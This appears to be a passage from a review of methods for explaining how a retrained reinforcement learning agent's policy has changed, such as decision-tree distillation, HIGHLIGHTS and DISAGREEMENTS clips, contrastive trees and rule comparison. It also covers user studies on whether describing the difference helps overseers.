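Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with a constructed example. The best policy goes left along a row of states and, at one of them, moves down to collect a large reward. A copy that always goes left matches the best policy everywhere except at that state, but earns nothing. A copy that always goes right differs from the best policy almost everywhere, but reaches another reward that is nearly as large. VIPER's weighting favours the second copy, which makes sense if the copy will replace the agent. The first copy would be much more useful to an overseer who wants to predict the agent's moves.

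Trees vary widely in size. A three-node tree, with one test and two actions, was enough for a version of Cart Pole. For Atari Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle in place of the screen image, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while an older method that weights all states equally needed 7,967. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a deep tree explains an action only in the sense that one can list the tests leading to it, and that a person can't work through the tree unaided.

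More recent methods try to use complexity only where the policy needs it. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the states into regions and fit a linear formula for the action in each. A state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest. The method starts with a single region. It then uses the agent's Q-values to rate the actions that the formula gives, places new centres among the states with the lowest ratings, and refits the formulas.

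In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One copy of the agent needed only three regions. In the region where the car starts, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position, v is its velocity and a positive force pushes it right. Anyone can use this formula to predict what the agent will do from a new starting point. If the car stands still at x = −0.5, the force is −0.64, so the agent backs up to the left. If it is already moving right at 0.03, the force is 0.55 and the agent drives on.

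Deproost and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 20 runs on each. The table gives the average returns and the average number of regions.

| | Network's return | Copy's return | Share kept | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal (navigation) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 89% | 3.6 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 97% | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 96% | 55.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 72% | 116.7 |

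The copies are both short and good in the two simplest tasks. In Bipedal Walker, the overseer would have to read more than 100 formulas, each with 24 variables, to understand a copy that loses over a quarter of the return. The return also measures how well a copy performs, not how often it takes the same action as the network. As the example of the row of states shows, a copy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

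### Choosing clips to show

The other family of methods leaves the policy as it is and shows the overseer a policy summary. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) aims to pick the moments at which the agent's choice matters most. As it runs the agent in simulation, the algorithm scores each state's importance, keeps the k highest-scoring states, and saves a clip of what happened just before and after each. After choosing a state, it skips the next few so that the clips don't overlap.

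In the original version, the score was the gap between the best and worst Q-values. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, replaced the worst value with the second best:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

They made this change because the Atari version of Pac-Man has nine actions, some of which do much the same thing. An agent may hardly ever try some of them, so it never learns accurate Q-values for them, and the worst value can be arbitrarily low.

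A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also tries to avoid showing similar moments. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. An unusual moment can therefore stay in the summary even if it is less important than others.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that had played 200, 400 or 2,000 training games of Ms. Pac-Man. They showed 40 people five clips of each of two agents and asked which agent they would choose to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips, and the more varied summaries helped further with the hardest pair. The agents differed only in how long they had trained,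 so the results are encouraging for an overseer comparing versions of an agent, at least when one is clearly more capable.

Clips require less of the overseer than a tree with hundreds of nodes, and they work for agents that see only pixels. However, they show only a few states out of perhaps millions, and the overseer has to guess the rest. Gajcin and Dusparic consider clips inappropriate for agents without visual input, such as personal assistants.

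### How separate summaries can hide a change

Suppose the delivery robot's building has five squares beside staircases, where a wrong move would lower the return by about 50. The junction has an importance score of 7 − 6 = 1 for the old robot and 6 − 4 = 2 for the new one. If each summary has room for five clips, both show the robot avoiding the stairs five times. Neither shows the junction unless it is close enough to a staircase to appear in the same clip.

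The junction could easily be left out of the summary even without the stairs. On an ordinary stretch of corridor, where the only alternative is to turn back, a wrong move adds two steps, one out and one back, so even these squares score 2. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes the junction more likely to be included by preventing similar staircases from taking every place, but it still doesn't give priority to squares where the robot's action has changed.

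In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) argue that two good agents are likely to find the same states important, such as those where they reach a goal or escape a danger, and to take the same action there. Their summaries will then look alike, even if their policies differ in many other states. If the summaries do differ, the overseer sees the two agents in different situations and still doesn't know how each would have acted in the other's place. Amitai and Amir therefore select clips from states where the agents would act differently, and found that this helped people identify the better agent.

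Separate summaries can also suggest a change that hasn't happened. Suppose that at a second junction the wet route saves two steps but has a 30% chance of slipping. With a penalty of 10, the expected loss from slipping is 3, so the dry route is better by 1 and the old robot takes it. With a penalty of 40, the expected loss is 12 and the dry route is better by 10. The new robot still takes the dry route, but the higher score could bring this junction into its summary, and the overseer might think the robot had begun to avoid wet floors there.

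People may not notice when a summary is inadequate. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose correctly between the agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games, but these people were no more confident than those who had seen random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out. An overseer who sees two nearly identical summaries could easily conclude that retraining changed nothing.

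### Comparing two trees

Readable models cover every state, so in principle they avoid this problem, but the overseer has to compare two trees by eye, and the same policy can produce trees that look different. Suppose the robot goes north if its row is above 5 and its column is above 3, and otherwise goes east. One tree might test the row first and another the column, even though both give the same action on every square.

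For example, Deproost and colleagues copied one navigation policy twice, changing only the minimum distance at which a state could seed a new region. One copy had nine regions and the other had three, but they behaved similarly. If an overseer received the first copy as a description of an agent before retraining and the second as a description of it afterward, retraining would seem to have transformed the agent.

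Copying errors also make comparing the trees less reliable. Suppose each robot's tree gets 97% of the squares right, which was the best accuracy in the follow-up to Madumal and colleagues' work. The two trees could then differ on 6 squares where the robots act alike. If the new tree was wrong about the junction, the one real change might not appear. This is more likely for changes where little is at stake, because VIPER's weights give those states the fewest training examples.

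Defenders of complete explanations can reply that if the new tree is small and faithful, the overseer can read it and decide whether the behaviour it describes is acceptable, without comparing it to the old tree. This takes seconds for the three-node tree that balances a pole, and it may reveal old faults as well as new ones.

The reply is convincing for simple agents, but the two conditions it depends on become harder to meet together as tasks get more difficult. A perfect score in Pong took 769 nodes, and in Bipedal Walker even 117 regions weren't enough for a good copy. Rereading a model of that size after every retraining would be slow, and the overseer could easily miss the one branch that matters.

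Software could instead compare the trees and list the states where they give different actions. But that list would describe how the two policies differ, and the software could produce a more accurate list by comparing the agents directly.

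## The case for describing the difference between two policies

A program can list the states in which two policies act differently without first copying either policy into a readable model. For an overseer who has worked with the old version for months, that list contains everything new in the agent's choice of actions. A complete explanation of the new policy also includes these differences, but mixes them with much that the overseer already knows.

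Suppose the delivery robot has four possible moves on each of its 100 squares. Someone who knows nothing about the robot would need to ask 200 yes-or-no questions to learn the whole policy, two for each square. An overseer who knows the old policy, and knows that the move has changed on exactly one square, needs at most nine. The change could be on any of 100 squares and to any of three new moves, and nine questions are enough to identify one of these 300 possibilities. If the move had changed on 60 squares, the overseer would need 189 questions, almost as many as someone who knew nothing about the robot.

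The overseer can also still rely on past experience and old safety tests for every trip that avoids the junction, because the two robots behave the same way on those trips. Local explanations become more useful too, because the overseer now knows which decision to ask about. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which studied how people judge updated policies, likewise stresses comparative explanations that make the change easy to see.

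### Stating an action only where it has changed

A global contrastive explanation, as Narayanan and colleagues define it, gives the agent's action only in states where it differs from the known policy's action. In all other states, readers have to supply the action themselves, so the explanation's usefulness depends on how well they know that policy.

Narayanan and colleagues write the explanation as a decision tree. Their agents move around a maze of 20 by 20 squares, and the known policy belongs to a player called Alice. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her way. Some leaves of the tree give the agent's action, and the others read "same as Alice". To build the tree, they sample 10,000 states, label each according to the definition, and train the tree to predict the labels. They use only trees that correctly label at least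 99% of the held-out test states.

That standard would be too lax for an agent that has barely changed. For the delivery robot, a tree with a single leaf reading "same as the old version" is right on 99 of the 100 squares. A better test is the share of changed states that the explanation identifies, which is zero here.

A contrastive tree can also be longer than a complete one. If an agent always tried to move up, its complete tree would have a single leaf, but the contrastive tree would need at least one test to separate the squares where Alice also moves up from those where she doesn't. Narayanan and colleagues deliberately included policies whose complete trees had four or five leaves and whose contrastive trees had nine or ten. The length of a contrastive tree depends on how simply one can describe the places where the policies differ. A change to every square of one corridor may take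 a single rule, while a change to ten squares scattered around the building may take ten. Narayanan and colleagues' experiment with people also gives some reason to doubt that a shorter tree is easier to use.

### From changed states to a sentence

Yao and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, which is to produce a sentence that names each change in the order the agent will meet it and then gives the expected effect on outcomes the user cares about. Their method must also handle chance and agents with too many states to list.

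It starts by looking for what they call diverging states. Let a_old and a_new be the most likely actions of the two policies in state s, and let s′_old and s′_new be the most likely next states. The state is diverging if it meets both of these conditions:

a_old ≠ a_new, or |π_old(a_old | s) − π_new(a_new | s)| > κ_π

s′_old ≠ s′_new, or |T(s′_old | s, π_old) − T(s′_new | s, π_new)| > κ_T

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a, T is the probability of reaching a given next state, and κ_π and κ_T are thresholds that developers choose for each task. If the policies and the environment are deterministic, the test is whether the policies take different actions that lead to different next states. This is stricter than the test for a disagreement state, which only requires different actions.

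The condition on next states excludes cases where the two policies choose different actions but reach the same state. If the old robot leaves the mail room by the left door, the new one leaves by the right door, and both doors open onto the same square, the overseer probably doesn't need to know. But two actions can lead to the same state and still have different effects along the way. If the robot scratches the right door every time it goes through, the explanation would omit the change of door unless the state included the scratches.

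The focus on likely events is riskier. Suppose the old robot crosses a wet square slowly, with a 3% chance of slipping, and the new one crosses it fast, with a 10% chance. For both, the most likely next state is the square on the far side, with probabilities of 97% and 90%. With κ_T set at 0.1, the difference of 0.07 is too small to count, so the explanation omits a change that more than triples the risk of slipping. Yao and colleagues argue that real policies are often nearly deterministic, but an agent that always takes the same action can still face a rare and serious accident.

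To find diverging states in a large problem, the method runs the policies in the environment or in a model of it. Whenever the run reaches a diverging state, it splits in two, with one branch following the old policy and the other following the new one. Each branch can split again, so the search covers states that the agent reaches only after one or more changes, and ignores states that neither policy would lead to. The number of branches can grow exponentially, with three successive splits producing up to 8 branches and 20 producing more than a million, so developers limit the number of splits. Yao and colleagues report that the search often finds enough diverging states with a small limit, and they expect early differences to affect the outcome most. If only recorded data is available, the method checks each recorded state instead.

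The next step groups the diverging states into regions. Each state gets a label for its pair of actions, such as "dry instead of wet", or a label for no change. A program then learns short rules that predict the labels, such as "x is between 0 and 0.1 and y is between 0.2 and 0.3". It starts with the smallest group and removes those states before moving on to the next. This should help with rare changes, which a program optimized only for overall accuracy could ignore, as with the single-leaf tree.

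### Adding the outcomes

Users choose the outcomes, which need not be part of the reward. For each one, the method estimates the expected total under the old policy and a confidence interval for the total under the new policy. The new policy is better if the whole interval lies above the old estimate and worse if it all lies below. Otherwise the difference is unknown. Only the new policy gets an interval, because Yao and colleagues assume that the old one has usually run long enough to give a good estimate.

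Suppose the building manager wants to know how often the robot arrives without slipping. The old robot arrives without slipping on 90% of its trips. If the new robot makes ten test trips without a slip, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 100%. That range includes 90%, so the manager can't yet tell whether the new robot is better. After 100 trips without a slip, the interval runs from 96% to 100%, which is entirely above 90%, so the manager can conclude that the new robot is better.

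Developers often cannot try out the new policy, for example when it recommends treatments for patients. In such cases, Yao and colleagues fit a model of the environment to the recorded data and simulate the new policy in it. They repeat this with resampled data to get an interval that shows how much the result varies. The interval is trustworthy only if the data cover the situations the new policy leads to.

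Outcomes of this kind are totals over one run. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour more broadly, as any function that assigns a number to a policy, so a behaviour can capture patterns across many runs. However, the paper doesn't implement an explanation method.

To write the explanation, the method follows the new policy from each starting state and lists, in order, the diverging regions it passes through. It then groups the starting states that have the same list and outcomes, and fills in a template. For the robot, the sentence would name a starting point, such as the mail room, then the change at the junction and its expected effects.

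### Two worked examples

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has 11 states and two actions, 0 and 1. The user cares about how long the run is and how often it visits two desired states, s2 and s6. In s0, the old and new policies choose different actions, but both actions lead to the same next state, so s0 doesn't count as a diverging state. In s1, the old policy takes action 0 and the new one takes action 1, which adds a step and passes through s2. The same happens in s5, where action 1 leads through s6. The two policies agree everywhere else.

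Yao and colleagues print a separate sentence for each starting state from s0 to s5. The table groups those that share the same changes.

| Start of the run | What the new policy does differently | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| s0 or s1 | Takes action 1 instead of 0 in s1, and again in s5 | Longer run, but "more visits to desired states" |
| s2, s3, s4 or s5 | Takes action 1 instead of 0 in s5 | Longer run, but more visits to desired states |
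| s6 to s10 | Nothing | No difference |

The last row shows a weakness of the outcome labels. The policies act identically from s6 onwards, so their outcomes must be the same. Yet a comparison of outcomes alone labels the difference as unknown, because the old estimate falls inside the new interval. An overseer who saw only this label couldn't tell whether the policies were equally good or the developers had too little data.

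Yao and colleagues also show what two earlier methods would produce for this agent. A method by Sukkerd and colleagues would report the longer run and the extra visits without identifying the actions responsible. A method by van der Waa and colleagues would describe both detours in a run from s0. That description is about as short as the new one, but it covers only one starting state.

In the other example, an agent crosses a square area from the bottom left to the right-hand edge, and the user wants it to stay in a horizontal band a little way up. Under the old policy, the agent climbs to the band and follows it across. Under the policy with the highest return, it leaves the band and travels above it, where it can collect extra rewards. The explanation lists three changes. The agent goes north instead of east when it reaches the band, and at two later points it goes east instead of south.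 It therefore spends less time in the band but collects more reward.

The two later changes are in places the old agent never visits. From its starting area it always enters the band and stays there, so an overseer who had watched every run would never have seen it turn south above the band. "Instead of south" refers to what the old policy would do if someone put the agent there. Likewise, the new delivery robot may well act on the dry route as the old one would have, but nobody has seen the old one drive there, and tests of its usual trips didn't cover that route. Someone who knows the old version only from watching it therefore needs a complete description of the new route, including the squares where the policies agree.

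### Limiting the change in advance

If two policies differ in many places, even a good contrastive explanation will be long. Yao and colleagues therefore look for the best new policy that differs little from the old one, rather than retraining an agent freely and then explaining the result, as is usual.

Each time the agent takes an action other than the old policy's most likely one, it incurs a cost of 1. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during one run. The method chooses these numbers to

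maximise the sum of x(s, a) × R(s, a)

subject to: the sum of x(s, a) × C(s, a) ≤ κ

where R(s, a) is the reward, C(s, a) is 1 for a changed action and 0 otherwise, and κ is the budget. Further constraints ensure that the numbers describe a possible run and that the policy picks only one action in each state. A standard solver can find the best answer when the number of states is small.

With a slip penalty of 40, switching to the dry route gains the robot 2 points per trip and requires changing one action. If every trip passes through the junction, the switch fits within a budget of 1 but not 0.5. If only half of the trips pass through it, the expected number of changed actions per trip is 0.5, so the smaller budget is enough.

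The budget thus limits the expected number of changed actions per run, which only approximates the explanation's length. Suppose a run is a full day, and the robot passes the junction 20 times a day. The switch to the dry route then counts as 20 changed actions, although one clause explains it. Now suppose the developers change the robot's action on 20 different squares, each of which the robot visits once every 100 days. The expected number of changed actions is only 0.2 per day, but the explanation may need 20 clauses. This is a problem for an overseer who worries about rare accidents, because the budget allows many changes in unusual situations, where nobody is likely to notice them by watching.

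An agent with continuous states has infinitely many values of x(s, a), so the method needs a set of candidate policies to start from. It finds the regions where these policies differ from the old one, treats each region as a single state, and solves the resulting smaller problem.

Yao and colleagues compared their method with policy iteration, a standard technique that repeatedly switches to the action with the largest gain. In the 11-state problem, policy iteration found only some of the compromises between the old policy and the best one. In the navigation task, it found only the best policy. Their constrained method found all the compromises, including one limited to two changes that collects less reward but stays in the desired band for longer. A user who cares about the band might prefer it, and its explanation is shorter. Yao and colleagues ran no study with people, so their claim that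 such explanations are easier to understand rests on these examples.

### Showing both agents in the same situation

The rules that define a region only make sense if the state is made up of quantities people understand, such as coordinates. For agents in games or traffic, Amitai and Amir instead show the difference in clips. Their DISAGREEMENTS algorithm lets one agent lead while the other, the disagreer, follows.

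1. Start a run in a simulator, with the leader choosing every action.
2. In each state, also compute which action the disagreer would take.
3. If the two actions differ, save the state. Let the disagreer act from there for a fixed number of steps and record where it goes.
4. Restore the saved state and let the leader continue until the next disagreement.
5. After several runs, swap the roles and repeat.
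6. Rank the disagreements and make clips of the most important ones, with both agents visible in the same scene.

Swapping the roles is important because the leader determines which states the search reaches. When the old robot leads, every run takes the wet route at the junction. The new robot branches off onto the dry route for a few steps, but the algorithm looks for further disagreements on that route only when the new robot leads.

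This search takes much less computation than the branching runs of Yao and colleagues. If a run contains 40 disagreements and the disagreer acts for ten steps after each one, the simulator computes 400 extra steps. A branching run that splits in two at 40 successive points could produce about a trillion branches. But DISAGREEMENTS can miss states that the agent would reach only by switching between the two policies several times.

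In their experiments, Amitai and Amir used ten runs and showed five clips. Each clip contained ten states for Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and 20 for a simulated highway. Half of the states in each clip came after the disagreement.

DISAGREEMENTS selects only clips in which the two agents begin to differ, whereas separate summaries can both show the robot avoiding the same staircases. If the search reaches the junction, it will find the change there, even if a wrong move at the junction matters far less than one near the stairs. The method requires agents that choose actions by Q-values and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The overseer sees what the two agents do but not why, and has to generalise from five clips.

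### Which disagreements to show

Two agents may disagree in thousands of states, so the value of showing five clips depends heavily on how the disagreements are ranked. Amitai and Amir rank them by comparing the states in which the agents end up. They reject ranking by how poorly each agent rates the other's action, because a disagreement may have no lasting effect. For example, one car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, but a few seconds later both are in the same place.

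Q-values from two agents may be on different scales, so the algorithm first converts each agent's values to a range from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there. The algorithm adds the two agents' values together, giving V(s) = V_leader(s) + V_disagreer(s). If the leader ends up in state x and the disagreer in state y, then

importance = |V(x) − V(y)|

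This works well when one agent plays better. In the first row below, both agents value the leader's end state more highly. In the second row, each agent values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3.

| | Combined value of x | Combined value of y | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents prefer x | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Each agent prefers its own end state | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

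The second disagreement is at least as sharp as the first, but it comes last in the ranking. Rearranging the formula shows why:

importance = |(V_leader(x) − V_leader(y)) − (V_disagreer(y) − V_disagreer(x))|

The first bracket measures how strongly the leader prefers its own end state, and the second measures how strongly the disagreer prefers its own. The algorithm subtracts one from the other, so equally strong and opposite preferences cancel out. A disagreement scores highest when one agent ends up in a state that both consider poor.

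That ranking is sensible for someone who wants to know which of two agents is more skilled, but poor for an overseer whose agent's rewards have changed. After the developers raised the slip penalty, the new robot preferred dry floors while the old one still preferred the shorter route. If the agent had changed in many places for the same reason, the ranking would put those changes near the bottom, below any cases where one version had made a mistake. Amitai and Amir mention users who want a choice between cautious and fast cars, a difference that their formula can cancel out. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* criticises earlier comparison methods for ignoring preferences, and its filter keeps disagreements in which the two agents value their own outcomes about equally.

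Changing the rewards can also distort the scales. Suppose that, in a building without stairs, the old robot's Q-values run from −10 to 10, and the higher slip penalty stretches the new robot's range to −40 to 10. Dividing by these ranges turns a 2-point preference into 0.10 for the old robot and 0.04 for the new one. The old robot's preferences would then have 2.5 times the weight, although the overseer is trying to understand the new robot.

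Like Contrastive Highlights, the ranking gives the junction an importance of 0 if both robots reach the office before the clip ends. Amitai and Amir also exclude clips in which the agents are in the same second-to-last state, so the junction would not appear at all, even if it were the only place in the building where the robots disagree. The overseer can avoid this by shortening the clip, but a short clip may end before it shows the consequences of a decision.

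The algorithm could easily keep preferences from cancelling by adding the sizes of the two agents' preferences between x and y. The first disagreement in the table would then score 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and the second 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Two cars that ended up in the same place would still score 0, so the new score would not reflect harm on the way there, such as a slip on the wet route. To capture that harm, the ranking would have to include the rewards that the agents collect during the clip.

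### Comparing rules across training

Developers can also follow how a policy changes as the agent learns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts a set of rules from an agent at successive points in its training. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of logical rules consistent with a list of examples, which here are the states the agent met and the actions it took.

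People first have to choose the terms for the rules. In a task called Intersection, where the agent controls the speed of a car at a crossing, the terms describe, for instance, whether another vehicle is on the crossing or closer than a certain distance. The rules from the end of training show that the car mainly adjusts its speed to its distance from crossing vehicles and speeds up only if nothing is in the way.

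Veronese and colleagues compare two sets of rules in two ways. Syntactic distance measures how much their wording differs. For each action, it is the fraction of all rule conditions that appear in only one of the two sets. Semantic distance is calculated the same way from the conclusions each set produces in the same state, averaged over many states.

The two measures can give very different values. Suppose the old rules send the robot down the dry route "if the floor ahead is wet", and the new rules do so "if the robot is at the junction". If the junction is the only place with a wet floor ahead, the syntactic distance for that action is 1, the maximum, while the semantic distance is 0. An overseer looking for behaviour changes needs the semantic distance, but averaging it over all squares can hide a local change. If the robot switches from the wet route to the dry one, the semantic distance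 is 1 at the junction and 0 on the other 99 squares, so the average is 0.01.

In Intersection, Veronese and colleagues took the rules after each batch of 100 episodes and measured two distances between them and the final rules. Both distances fell slowly during training, the semantic one more steadily. The researchers conclude that the agent was settling into a consistent strategy even while the wording of its rules continued to vary. The measurements show how close the agent was to its final policy but not how much it changed from one batch to the next, because two early versions can be equally far from the final rules and still behave quite differently from each other.

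Veronese and colleagues also studied two tasks with several agents, a warehouse where two robots fetch shelves together and a game where two agents defend a landmark against a third. In these tasks, they measured distances between different agents at the same stage of training, rather than between versions of one agent. The distances kept changing after the average return levelled off, and they infer that the policies were still changing too. If they are right, an overseer who monitored only the return would have missed these policy changes.

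The evidence for this is weaker in the warehouse, where the rules describe the robots badly. The rules matched about 8% of the robots' actions at the start of training and just under 30% when the return levelled off. They fit shelf loading much better than movement. When rules miss most of what an agent does, a change in the rules may reflect a change in the copy instead of the agent. Veronese and colleagues also ran no test with people, because they wanted measures that don't depend on a particular audience.

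An overseer would find it more useful to compare the rules of the version they knew with those of the new one. The definitions allow this, since they apply to any two sets of rules. The developers could then put both agents in the states where the rules conflict and check whether they actually act differently.

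## Is a description of the difference easier to use than a complete one?

A list of changes is usually shorter than a complete description, but an overseer who only half remembers the old policy has to reconstruct it while reading the list. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that reports on how an updated model has changed may overload its users and so do more harm than good.

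Narayanan and colleagues tested whether the shorter description is worth this extra effort.

### The maze experiment

The study used the 20-by-20 maze described earlier. In a contrastive tree, some leaves give an action and others read "same as Alice". Narayanan and colleagues used randomly generated rules, rather than trained agents, to assign moves to parts of the maze, then fitted a complete tree and a contrastive tree to each set of rules. Before the contrastive questions, participants memorised Alice's policy and had to answer five practice questions about it correctly. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% could still predict Alice's move.

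Each question showed the maze with the agent's square marked and a tree beside it. Participants chose whether the agent would move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Suppose the agent is at height 6 and the tree leads to "same as Alice". The participant has to remember that Alice goes up when she is below 10, then check that nothing blocks the square above. In a complete tree, every leaf gives the move directly.

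Small trees were three tests deep and had four or five leaves, while large trees were five tests deep and had nine or ten. The sizes of the two kinds of explanation varied independently, which made four conditions. Each person answered eight questions, one with each kind of explanation in each condition, and never saw the same policy twice. Participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed, so the researchers expected differences to appear mainly in response times. Participants also rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5.

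The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded the 36 who failed the practice questions twice, leaving 51 for the analysis. They also dropped a few answers that took more than two minutes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
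| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The paper's text gives p = 0.007 for the difference in response times with two large trees, but its appendix gives p = 0.00007. The appendix value fits the reported t statistic of −4.33, and the difference is significant either way.

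Complete explanations did better on at least one measure in each of the three conditions where they were no larger than the contrastive ones. Accuracy was also 6 to 11 percentage points higher with complete explanations in these conditions. None of these accuracy differences is significant, but they give no sign that people who spent longer on the contrastive trees got more answers right.

Contrastive explanations never did significantly better than complete ones, even when the complete tree had about twice as many leaves. In that condition, accuracy was 0.92 with the contrastive tree and 0.84 with the complete one. The reported test statistic implies that only eight participants answered exactly one of the two questions correctly, and that six of them did so with the contrastive tree. Even a seven-to-one split would not have been significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate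 advantage for contrastive explanations.

### Why the smaller tree did not win

The number of tests a reader has to make may be part of the answer. Alice's rule takes two tests, whether her height is below 10 and whether something blocks her way. Half of the contrastive questions led to "same as Alice", so her rule added one test on average. When both trees are small, a reader makes up to three tests with the complete tree and about four with the contrastive one. When the complete tree is large and the contrastive one is small, the counts are five and four, so halving the number of leaves saves only one test. By this count, contrastive trees should be slower in three conditions and slightly faster in the fourth, which is roughly what happened.

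One result in the appendix, from a test called "contrast reference impact" (p = 0.60), doesn't fit this account. The paper doesn't describe the test, but if it compares questions that ended in "same as Alice" with questions that ended in a move, as its name suggests, then working out Alice's move took no measurable extra time. The slowdown might instead come from keeping her rule in mind throughout, or from reading a tree with two kinds of leaf. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the effort of remembering the reference policy but don't settle on a cause.

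An earlier experiment from the same laboratory supports the idea that references take readers time to follow. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules for choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added roughly 10 seconds to the response time, and increasing the number of newly defined concepts from one to five added about 20. Each new concept therefore added as much time as several extra lines. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out wherever it was needed than when they defined it once and then used its name. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy.

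"Same as Alice" is much like one of these named concepts, and a complete tree spells out what it stands for. Participants in both studies had only just learned the concept or policy. An overseer who has watched the old robot for months might not have the same difficulty, because they already know what "same as the old version" means.

### Predicting a move and finding a change

The largest tree in the maze study had only ten leaves, because Narayanan and colleagues chose sizes that would fit on a screen. They expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably with complete trees that are much larger. The gap in size is greater for the delivery robot, where the difference is one line and a complete list has 100 entries.

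However, even that gap matters less than it seems for predicting a single move. An overseer with a map of arrows can find the robot's square and ignore the other 99, and a well-balanced tree with 100 leaves takes at most seven tests. Trained readers can also use trees somewhat larger than those in the maze. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning saw a tree of 31 nodes (16 leaves if every test has two outcomes) that imitated a model of diabetes risk, and 91% answered a question about it correctly.

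Trees also suit prediction tasks. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that people can simulate a tree in their heads to check what the agent would do. In the maze, the tree stayed on the screen, so the questions measured how easily people could follow it, not what they had learned about the agent.

After retraining, an overseer instead has to find the squares where the robot's move has changed. A contrastive explanation lists these squares, but an overseer with a complete map has to search for them. The maze study doesn't show which would work better, because none of its participants had to look for a change.

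An experiment on computer security comes closer. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) asked 41 people to review changes to access-control policies, the rules for who can access a system's data. The old and new versions looked different but allowed the same access. When people read the raw files, only 18 of the 41 correctly answered that the new version added no access, and only 16 that it removed none. With a tool that showed the policies' scope and any changes, those numbers rose to 39 and 38, and the average time fell from 186 to 106 seconds.

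The tool also presented the rules in a more readable form, so stating the difference may not account for all of the improvement. Still, more than half of the people who compared two complete descriptions saw changes that weren't there. Overseers could make the same mistake with two trees that describe one policy in different ways.

### Other limits of the maze study

The decision trees for the maze were nearly perfect copies of the policies, so the study doesn't show how people cope with an explanation that is sometimes wrong. Trees distilled from a neural network are often much less accurate.

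The policies were also unusual because they were random rules with no purpose. A trained agent generally has something it is trying to reach or avoid, which helps people guess its moves. The argument for contrastive explanations is strongest for agents that have barely changed, but Narayanan and colleagues chose the policies by the size of their trees, not by how often the agents acted like Alice, so Lipton's condition that the fact and the foil should be largely similar may not have held.

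The exclusions removed 41% of the recruits, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. Each condition also used only two policies, so one awkward tree could have affected that condition's result.

The study is good evidence that complete explanations are easier to use than descriptions of the difference for predicting an agent's next move when the trees are small and the reference policy is newly learned. It also undermines the assumption that people will find a contrast easier simply because everyday explanations are contrastive.

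### Later findings

Nobody seems to have published a replication. Several other studies compare explanations with and without a contrast, but they use different agents or measure something else. *Assessing Policy Updates*, for example, found that contrastive demonstrations helped people judge whether an update had improved an agent, which is a different task from predicting its moves.

The result that looks most favourable to contrasts between whole policies comes from an older study, *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020). It showed 99 people a mobile robot's planned route with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and asked them whether the route was the best available for a given set of priorities. Half of them also saw up to three alternative plans, with what the robot would gain and lose with each. Their odds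 of answering correctly were 3.8 times as high as the other participants'. The study's estimates imply that when the robot's plan did not match the priorities, about 75% of people would answer correctly with the alternatives and 44% without them.

However, the group without alternatives had less information. They had a full account of the robot's own plan but not of the other options, which they needed to judge whether the plan was the best available. The experiment shows that alternatives are useful for this judgement, but it doesn't test a contrast against a complete explanation containing the same information.

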